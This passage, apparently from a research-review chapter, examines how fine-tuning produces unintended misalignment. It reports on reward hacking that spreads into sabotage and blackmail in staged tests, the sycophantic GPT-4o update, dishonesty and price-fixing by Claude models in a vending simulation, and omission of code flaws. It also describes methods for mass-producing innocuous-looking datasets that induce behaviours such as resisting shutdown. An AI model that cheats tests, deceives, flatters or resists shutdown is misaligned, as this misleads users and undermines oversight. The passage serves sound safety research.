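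Domingues and colleagues consider the mechanism unresolved because each camp has used different data, models and training methods. The two main accounts also overlap more than their supporters suggest. Nadaf's experiment shows that a direction present before fine-tuning is enough to produce the harm, while the experiments on distance and format show that the training data determine how far the harm reaches and in which conversations it appears. Most of these findings would fit a persona that exists before fine-tuning and that different data strengthen to different degrees. The failed transfer between the two Olmo models suggests there may be several such personas.

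### Cheating on programming tasks

In these experiments, researchers wrote bad answers on purpose. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a similar change can begin with reward hacking, a fault that developers encounter in normal work. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to program. The model attempts a task, and an automatic check, usually a set of tests, decides the reward. Reward hacking occurs when a model passes the tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid's team trained models on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because they allowed reward hacking.

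*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises how the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways, including by cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share the developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was to present cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. With this change, the models still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly. This method, called inoculation prompting, follows the same logic as the teaching control, since the model has permission to cheat and so is doing nothing wrong.

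Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models cheated almost every time. The researchers then put them in staged situations, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, a model that assisted with trading could frame a human colleague to gain a larger role. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations than models trained on problems with correct tests, but those that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

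Jose and Stastny tried giving the model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. After the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

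Other results are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real programming tasks made a model more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which inoculation had no measurable benefit. Even where inoculation works, the instruction it uses can later trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on plainly false trivia answers while instructing it to answer trivia falsely and everything else truthfully. When they then gave it the same instruction with the eight standard questions, 12% to 22% of its answers were misaligned, depending on which model had written the training answers.

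### Disputes over measurement

Many of these percentages depend on how the answers were scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers several times, changing only the judging model and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

The threshold matters because judges give some scores more often than others. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers, giving 40 of them 20 or less, 80 exactly 30, and the rest above 30. The misalignment rate is 4% if misaligned means "below 30" and 12% if it means "30 or below". Two laboratories using these different definitions could report a threefold difference between models that behave identically.

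Gupta and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on strange but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Anyone who reports a rate of 6% for a harmful dataset therefore needs to show the rate for the same model trained on harmless data. The original insecure-code study made this comparison by training on secure code, but many later studies have no equivalent control.

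A model can also appear misaligned because fine-tuning has made it less competent. For example, a model that has become worse at medicine can give dangerous medical advice by mistake. The coherence score filters out gibberish but not fluent errors. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in misaligned behaviour of the eight models, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so incompetence may explain part of its apparent misalignment. Incompetence is unlikely to explain the effect in general, because Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest increase and lost only 1.7 points.

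Reported fixes are open to the same doubts. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments that also seemed to show instant recovery, but traces most of it to the length of the answers. It reports that once the harmful and harmless examples were equally long, the models could be made misaligned repeatedly.

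A single rate can also miss the harm. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misconduct separately and expressed each change as a share of the room for getting worse,

Δ = (r<sub>after</sub> − r<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>before</sub>)

so that a rise in deception from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. Averaged over their eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers at all to the eight standard questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on this scale. A developer who relied on the usual test would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

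These objections make the exact rates unreliable, and comparisons between studies even less reliable. They do not refute the effect, because the best experiments compare models that differ only in their training answers and score them the same way. Domingues and colleagues found almost no increase in misconduct in models trained on good answers to the same prompts.

### Requirements for values the data never mention

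A company that fine-tunes a model to write code would normally base its requirements on the values that code affects. It might require that programs work and contain no known security holes, and a security scan would have immediately found the holes in Betley's 6,000 examples. But the company would have had no reason to require honesty or respect for human life, because none of the examples concerned either and the original model already behaved acceptably in both respects.

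Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so it puts every value the original model served at risk. In van de Poel's terms it is a redesign, and the company doing it becomes responsible for the model's honesty even if it only meant to change how the model writes Python. Before 2025 a company could have said it didn't know about this effect. Now that the effect is well known and a basic test is inexpensive, failing to look for it is closer to carelessness.

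Requirements on the training data would help, but they have to cover the requests as well as the answers. The harmful set and the teaching set contained the same insecure programs, so a check of the code alone would accept or reject both. The outdated bird names would pass any check for harmful content. Reviewers need to read each answer with its request and consider what sort of speaker would give it, a much vaguer standard than "no known security holes".

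The company also needs requirements it can check on the finished model. Following the control experiments, it could fine-tune a second copy on good answers to the same requests and require that the first copy be no more deceptive or dangerous than the second. If the first copy fails, the company can stop training earlier or use a lower learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o by lowering the rate, while losing 2% of the narrow skill.

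Tests should include some questions that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a question described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A company would have no particular reason to ask about fishing unless it knew about the poisoned recipes, in which case it would remove them.

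The rarer a failure is, the more answers a tester must read to find it. If 6% of answers are misaligned and each is independent of the others, a tester who reads 50 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair GPT-4o models trained on insecure code by training them on 10,000 harmless conversations. The repaired models looked normal on the standard questions, but when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string, 0.41% were still misaligned. To have the same 95% chance of seeing one of these, a tester would have to think of trying that format and then read about 730 answers.

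## Two released chatbots with unplanned flattery and dishonesty

Unlike Betley's team, commercial developers have caused milder faults by accident, through training meant to improve a product. This has happened even when they had already written down the value at stake. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them. OpenAI still released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. Anthropic's similar document, Claude's constitution, calls for honesty. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 and later found that the model's training had contributed to dishonest behaviour.

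### How the GPT-4o update came to reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into a new model. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer depends on whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each of these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

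The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

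A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by

(1 − w)(0.8 − 0.6) + w(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.6w

With w = 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.08, so a team that tested only this change would find that training still favoured frankness. If two other changes each cut the lead by 0.05, either one alone would leave it at 0.15, but all three changes together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training would then push the model towards flattery.

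Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer, but if they quit their job because of it, they may feel quite different a month later. OpenAI had wanted the model to be supportive, and acknowledged that even desirable qualities can have unintended side effects.

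### The tests that the update passed

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. The update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

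The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn good ratings. The model would therefore do well whether it had learned to give better answers or to flatter users. Recruiting more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. Amsterdam's pilot, by contrast, exposed Smart Check's bias because the city had decided beforehand to measure fairness as well as accuracy.

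OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In van de Poel's scheme, the Model Spec supplied a norm, but nobody had turned it into a requirement that a model must meet before release. One such requirement could be that the model should not rate a business plan more favourably when the user claims to have written it. A developer could check this automatically by submitting the same plans with and without the claim.

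Managers therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' unease. They chose the numbers, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

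The rollback was an example of the reversibility that van de Poel proposes as a meta-value, but it also removed any improvements in the update and could not undo advice people had already received. According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure was considerable.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block one. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early and comment on them directly. It would also announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. (It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.)

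OpenAI's most important promise was to block a release based on expert judgment, even when the metrics look good, because in April it had overridden a warning. Its plan to let users choose among several default personalities could undermine its effort to reduce flattery, since some people will choose the one that flatters them.

### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic disclosed the problem with Opus 4.7 on 28 May 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.8. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, some of Opus 4.7's training had focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other parties that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

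Anthropic's only explanation of the discovery is that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect its models' behaviour. It does not report training two otherwise identical models, one with the business training and one without. The experiments on insecure code used such comparisons to isolate a cause. Without one, it is impossible to say how much of the dishonesty came from the business training.

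The best public evidence of the behaviour comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email, manage stock and set prices, and its score is its final account balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, had all used deceptive or power-seeking tactics in this simulation, including lying about having paid refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In Opus 4.8, the company found only price-fixing, and less of it than before. Since Opus 4.6 already behaved badly, the training that Anthropic identified in Opus 4.7 cannot fully explain the behaviour unless Opus 4.6 had similar training.

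Deceiving a simulated supplier in a game about making money also differs from deceiving a user, and Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. But it was more honest in other tests too. In its release notice, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. In another test, Anthropic asked models to summarise the record of a programming session that had partly failed. Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls these tests relatively simple, and the two Opus versions may differ in other ways that affect honesty, so the removal of one kind of training may explain only part of the improvement.

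Andon Labs reports that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its written reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often been about integrity. This is another reason for caution, because a model that behaves well to avoid punishment may behave worse when punishment seems unlikely. In one run, Opus 4.8's reasoning addressed whether anyone would report it for collusion and concluded that the simulation's rules allowed it. The model then raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

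### What got worse when Anthropic removed the training

Opus 4.8 made much less money than its predecessor, and attackers could hijack it more easily through prompt injection in several settings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for a user, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. The table gives the system card's results for models that reasoned before acting and ran without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

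| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful injections per attempt, programming | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful injections per attempt, operating a computer | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful injections per attempt, web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic attributes the lost profit to Opus 4.8 falling for scams and negotiating badly, and Andon Labs found both weaknesses. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high.

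Some of the loss had other causes. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at maximum effort as at high effort, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more often, and Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget more. Opus 4.7 at maximum effort wrote about as much as Opus 4.8 at high effort, so those two runs make a fairer comparison. Opus 4.8 still finished with 47% less. It also left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks, which has no obvious connection to resisting manipulation.

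Anthropic does not attribute the prompt-injection results to the missing training, though training in robustness against adversarial agents could plausibly have helped. The improvement in web browsing is partly due to how the test was run, because professional attackers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 before trying them on other models.

Anthropic's safeguards, which include detectors that monitor a model's internal activity, close the gap between the two models for browsing but not for operating a computer, although Anthropic's summary states that they close it in practice. With the safeguards on, only 0.5% of browsing attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded. When the models operated a computer, 5.1% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.6% on Opus 4.7. An attacker with 200 attempts at each task succeeded on 8 of the 14 tasks against Opus 4.8 and on 2 against Opus 4.7.

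Anthropic therefore gave up some protection against fraud, and perhaps against hijacking, for the sake of honesty. These values are compatible in principle, since an honest buyer can bargain hard and recognise a swindle. They conflicted here because the training that taught the model to resist cheats also contributed to its dishonesty. A designer comparing the two values on paper would have had little reason to expect this.

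Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. Later results suggest that doing both is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive run while fabricating suppliers' bids. These results do not establish which training caused the behaviour.

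Anthropic's repair was also slower and less complete than OpenAI's. OpenAI restored a model it already had, while Anthropic corrected the fault in a successor released about six weeks after Opus 4.7. The successor was more honest but also easier to cheat.

### Quirks from combined training data

OpenAI's account of separate changes that cause problems in combination resembles what Murray and colleagues call "chunky" post-training. Developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The chunks also differ in incidental ways, such as vocabulary or layout, and a model can learn to treat those differences as cues. In the data for Tülu 3, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in one set of programming exercises. The finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions about other subjects with code.

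Other quirks make the model state falsehoods. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples teach it that the Allen Institute made it, but they were enough to make it sometimes claim that the Institute had made other companies' models too. It also sometimes falsely claims to have used software. In one set of mathematics problems, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of the answers used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to that tool, so it may make up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary questions without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell. Later training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics did not stop this behaviour.

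The search found similar errors in commercial models. A user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model called this an amusing little riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an innocent programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher", warning that it was probably illegal. Among the 75 results the search kept for each model, the share in which the model wrongly contradicted the user ranged from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates apply to the search's results, not to everyday use.

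Murray and colleagues traced causes only in Tülu 3, whose data are public, and only to example answers, whereas the GPT-4o fault came at least partly from rewards. Their early evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken a quirk learned from examples. They also found that instructions in a system prompt can suppress particular quirks, much as OpenAI's did that Sunday night. Adding instructions is quick and takes little effort, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the quirk may return when someone uses the model without them.

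### Whether these were ordinary testing failures

Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, a post on his software blog, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison suggests that we may not need a theory of emergent behaviour to explain why a company that did not test for flattery released a flattering model. Engineers often release faulty software, then find the missing test and add it.

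For GPT-4o, this is mostly right. OpenAI had named the fault in its own rules, its staff had discussed the risk, and it could easily have run a basic test. Testing the finished model would have revealed the fault even if OpenAI had not foreseen how the reward signals would interact. In van de Poel's terms, the cause was more a lack of care than ignorance. Such tests have since become common. The Opus 4.8 system card includes results from Petri, a public tool that scores models from several developers for sycophancy and other faults.

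Part of the harm was harder to foresee because it depended on how people used ChatGPT, which its designers did not control. OpenAI wrote that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery about a decision to stop taking medicine could do a great deal of damage, far more than flattery about a poem.

Adding the missing test also works only after someone has thought of the fault. No reasonable checklist would have included a test for whether a chatbot mistakes a parent's distress for a riddle. The search by Murray and colleagues finds specific cases that nobody anticipated, but someone must first describe in writing the kind of failure to look for, such as ignoring a user's distress.

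Opus 4.7 fits the deflating view least well, because a suitable test, Andon Labs' simulation, had already exposed deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6. But Anthropic did not know which training contributed to the dishonesty, or what else would change if it removed that training. Someone might have guessed that the business training contributed, since haggling rewards bluffing and researchers had known since 2025 that narrow training can have broad effects. Even so, Anthropic could not have worked out from that guess how much less honest the business training would make the model, or how much money the next model would send to swindlers without it.

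## Forecasting the side effects of training data

Anthropic connected some of Opus 4.7's dishonesty with its business training only after releasing the model. Researchers call such a problem a side effect of the data, meaning a change in behaviour outside the data's subject. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether anyone can predict side effects before training. One built a forecaster that does moderately well, and the other searched for side effects that are hard to predict, producing thousands of datasets.

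### What counts as an effect

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, introduced AlignmentForecastBench, a set of over 5,000 questions. For each question, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

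Ten of the datasets each have one flaw in one field, such as invented statistics in medical answers or flattery in business advice. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that contained the flaw but would probably pass a safety review. Six more datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public training corpora, and most of them have flawed examples mixed in.

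Chen and colleagues measure a failure mode by asking a model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. One of the four options in each question shows the misbehaviour. In a question that tests for sycophancy, a user thinks that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart, and the bad option praises their instinct.

An effect counts only if it passes two tests. The rise must be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it must be larger than

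τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause in the same model. Chen and colleagues chose the multiplier K for each model so that harmless data would pass no more than 5% of the time. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points on average, with σ = 0.3 and K = 2. The threshold is then 1 point, so a dataset that raises sycophancy by 0.8 points has no effect by this definition, even if the rise is statistically significant. This builds in the comparison with harmless data that many studies of emergent misalignment lack.

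Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using nine datasets that were also new to it. Developers are in the same position when they have to use results from old models and datasets to make a decision about a new model and new data. Testing on familiar datasets would have been too easy, because a forecaster fitted to results showing that a dataset corrupted eleven models could guess its effect on a twelfth with little regard to the dataset's contents.

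### Four signals in one formula

The forecaster combines four numbers, none of which requires training the new model on the new data. The first, α, is how often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. The second, γ, is a rating from 0 to 100 of how coherently the data pushes towards that failure mode. To produce it, GPT-5 samples between 100 and 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and another model rates the data from that report. The third, B, is the highest such rating for any of the 16 failure modes. The fourth, b, is how often the model chose the bad option before fine-tuning.

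A logistic regression turns them into a probability,

p = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b)

where σ is now the S-shaped function from the hinted scaling laws, and each signal counts in standard deviations above or below its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%, and if the failure mode is also unusually common (α = 1), to 71%.

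B, which measures how strongly the data pushes towards any misbehaviour, not just the kind in question, has by far the largest weight. Across the datasets, B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that appeared after training. This fits the persona account of emergent misalignment. Because B is the largest of the γ ratings, the two are nearly equal, and the forecasts are as good without γ. The negative weight on γ therefore does not mean that coherent corruption is safe.

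### How accurate the forecasts are

AUROC is one way to score a forecaster. It is the probability that the forecaster rated the effect as more likely in a random case where it appeared than in a random case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The formula scored 0.801. When Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading language models for a probability, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that had to forecast changes in themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

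AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster could get a perfect score while giving every case a probability above 90%. The Brier score, in which lower is again better, also checks the probabilities themselves. For yes-or-no questions it is the average of (p − y)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the effect appeared and 0 if it did not. Effects appeared in about 22% of the test cases. Someone who knew only this and always answered 0.22 would score

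0.22 × (0.22 − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 0.78 × (0.22 − 0)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.172

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Inkling (an open model), trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, simply asked | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Always answering 0.22 | 0.500 | 0.172 |

The formula's Brier score is about a fifth lower than the constant forecast's. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given the four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were so far off that always answering 0.22 would have been better.

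These scores are good enough for choosing which datasets to examine more closely, but not for approving or rejecting one. On a version of the test with equal numbers of effects and non-effects, the formula was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate on both, and 220 of 1,000 cases show an effect. It would then catch 153 of them, miss 67 and raise 236 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. A low base rate can make most of a welfare model's flags wrong for the same reason.

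Some of the formula's success comes from the base rate α, which measures how common each failure mode is. This rate alone scores 0.713, higher than any of the models that were simply asked for a prediction. But α is the same for every dataset, so it cannot help a developer choose between two of them. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets on one failure mode at a time, α scored exactly 0.5, while the full formula scored about 0.79.

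The formula is worse at predicting differences between models. For a given dataset and failure mode, only b differs between models, and it has little weight. Yet about 40% of the variation in the training results came from particular pairings of model and dataset, though some of that is noise. The formula therefore estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general, and could not have predicted that insecure code would affect GPT-4o more than most open models.

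The figure of 0.801 is also less certain than a test of 426 questions suggests. The questions involve only nine datasets, six of which come from the same corpus. When Chen and colleagues redrew the split between training and test data 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Removing the examples responsible

A forecast might also help developers find the examples that make a dataset risky. Chen and colleagues gave a language model each example, along with the forecast and the reasons for it, and had the model delete any example that showed a predicted fault. They repeated the process until no forecast exceeded its normal level for harmless data.

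They first tried a mixture with known bad examples. A quarter of it was programming help in which the assistant deliberately did shallow work. Without the forecast, the filter caught 2% of these examples, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the forecast, it caught 21%.

They then ran the filter on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public corpus, and it deleted 244. All 1,000 had passed OpenAI's check on fine-tuning data. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models compared picked up slightly less misbehaviour from the filtered data than from the full set. In GPT-4.1, bad answers rose by an average of 1.17 percentage points with the filter and 1.28 without it. Deleting 244 conversations at random worked better, with a rise of 0.73, but on two other models it worked worse than the filter.

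Chen and colleagues also ran a behavioural audit of GPT-4.1 with Petri. One model held conversations of up to 30 turns with each fine-tuned version, and another scored how concerning that version's behaviour was from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations, the average score was 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Before fine-tuning, the average was 2.82.

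One likely reason is that UltraChat contains little to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the added misbehaviour by 26% in one open model and 59% in another, again measured with the multiple-choice questions. A developer who filters a fairly clean dataset may discard a quarter of it for a benefit too small for users to notice.

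### A search for surprising datasets

The flaws in Chen and colleagues' data are subtle, but a reader who knows what to look for can find them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce automated the search for data that gives a reader far fewer clues to its side effects. Researchers had previously known of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, which they had found by accident or built by hand.

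They chose eight target behaviours. Some are dangerous, such as suggesting drink-driving, threatening the user or resisting shutdown. Others are merely odd, such as speaking as if from the nineteenth century or siding with aliens against humanity. They then defined three properties a dataset should have.

The first is elicitation, which means that training on the dataset makes the behaviour more common. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 150 examples and asked it between 75 and 96 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and the average score had to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's score before fine-tuning. The second is naturalness. A language model compared pairs of datasets and judged which was more like real post-training data, and they used the results to give each dataset a rating like a chess player's. The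 third is surprise, which they measured mainly by having three GPT-5.6 models read a dataset and guess which of the eight behaviours it would cause. A dataset counted as more surprising when more of the models guessed wrong.

One of their four search methods imitates evolution. A language model writes 200 short descriptions of possible datasets, and another writes datasets to match. The program fine-tunes the small model on each one and calculates the description's fitness,

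fitness = (benign score)<sup>0.8</sup> × (elicitation score)<sup>0.2</sup>

where the benign score combines naturalness and surprise. It keeps the fittest descriptions, fills the other places with slightly altered copies of good ones, and repeats this for 40 generations. The exponents favour data that looks innocent. A dataset with a benign score of 0.95 and an elicitation score of only 0.05 has a fitness of 0.53, while one that scores 0.4 and 0.8 has a fitness of 0.46. Across the eight behaviours, the search fine-tuned the small model about 190,000 times.

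Another method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite answers from real training data. The reward for each rewritten answer depends on how far training on it would push the small model towards the target behaviour. The other two methods start with a model instructed to show the behaviour. The first collects that model's answers to ordinary questions and removes any that hint at the behaviour, and the second uses the model to select examples from existing data.

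A long evolutionary search can end up exploiting weaknesses in its judges, so Ye and colleagues rescored the results with stronger models that the search had never used. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still produced the target behaviour and entered the collection. Some are more surprising than others, and all three guessing models failed to predict the behaviour in 20% of them.

One dataset in that 20% consists of cheerful help with cooking and homework, such as how to season taco meat without cumin and why children carry the one in addition. After training on it, Qwen3-1.7B's answers became more permissive about drink-driving, and its average score for that behaviour rose from 0.10 to 0.22. When a user who had drunk two glasses of wine asked about driving home, the model answered that they definitely could, then advised them not to drive for 24 hours. Many companies want this cheerful tone from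 an assistant, but in hindsight it may explain the effect, since one sample answer tells a tired cook that their shortcut will work perfectly.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models and three larger Qwen models on every dataset. In 72% of cases, the target behaviour became more common in all five models. The effects therefore depend largely on the data rather than on the quirks of one small model, so it makes sense to try to predict them from the data.

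Some of these effects may have little to do with the datasets' contents. Ye and colleagues compared each result with the model before fine-tuning, but later found that ordinary training data can also pass this test for some behaviours. For a follow-up collection, they added a comparison with 40 models trained on random examples from Tülu 3's data, which serves the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' threshold. When they retrained the small model on 540 datasets that had passed the stricter test, only 66% passed it again.

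### Researchers and a language model as predictors

Ye and colleagues tested whether experts could do better by asking 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The results exclude four researchers who failed to recognise the behaviour in a dataset that displayed it openly. The other 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets and were right 63% of the time.

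Every one of the 64 datasets turned out to cause at least one behaviour besides its target, and Ye and colleagues counted any of these behaviours as a correct answer. About half of the eight options were then correct for an average dataset, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. Under the original rule, which accepted only the target, the researchers scored 21%, compared with 12.5% by chance. They did only a little better than chance under either rule, but they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each guess, and a developer could spend longer reading.

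GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but much of that score came from one common answer. It made 192 attempts, three for each dataset, and named the target in 57% of them. In the other 82, it answered "resisting shutdown" 64 times. Because 43 of the 64 datasets caused that behaviour, 44 of those answers counted as correct. Always answering "resisting shutdown" without reading anything would have been right for about 67% of the datasets, slightly more than the researchers managed.

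Ye and colleagues suspect this behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model more likely to engage with questions about its own shutdown, which it used to answer with a stock disclaimer. The original rule therefore gives a fairer comparison, and the model still leads by a wide margin under it, 57% to 21%. Ye and colleagues picked the 64 datasets to include equal numbers that none, one, two or all three of the GPT-5.6 models had guessed correctly, so the 57% is not an estimate for datasets in general.

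This result does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that leading models forecast poorly, because the tasks were different. GPT-5.6 Sol only had to choose which of eight behaviours each of Ye and colleagues' datasets caused. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a model has to predict whether a particular effect will appear, and usually the effect does not appear. A developer with a new dataset also has to make this harder prediction, and has no list of eight behaviours to choose from.

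### Subliminal learning

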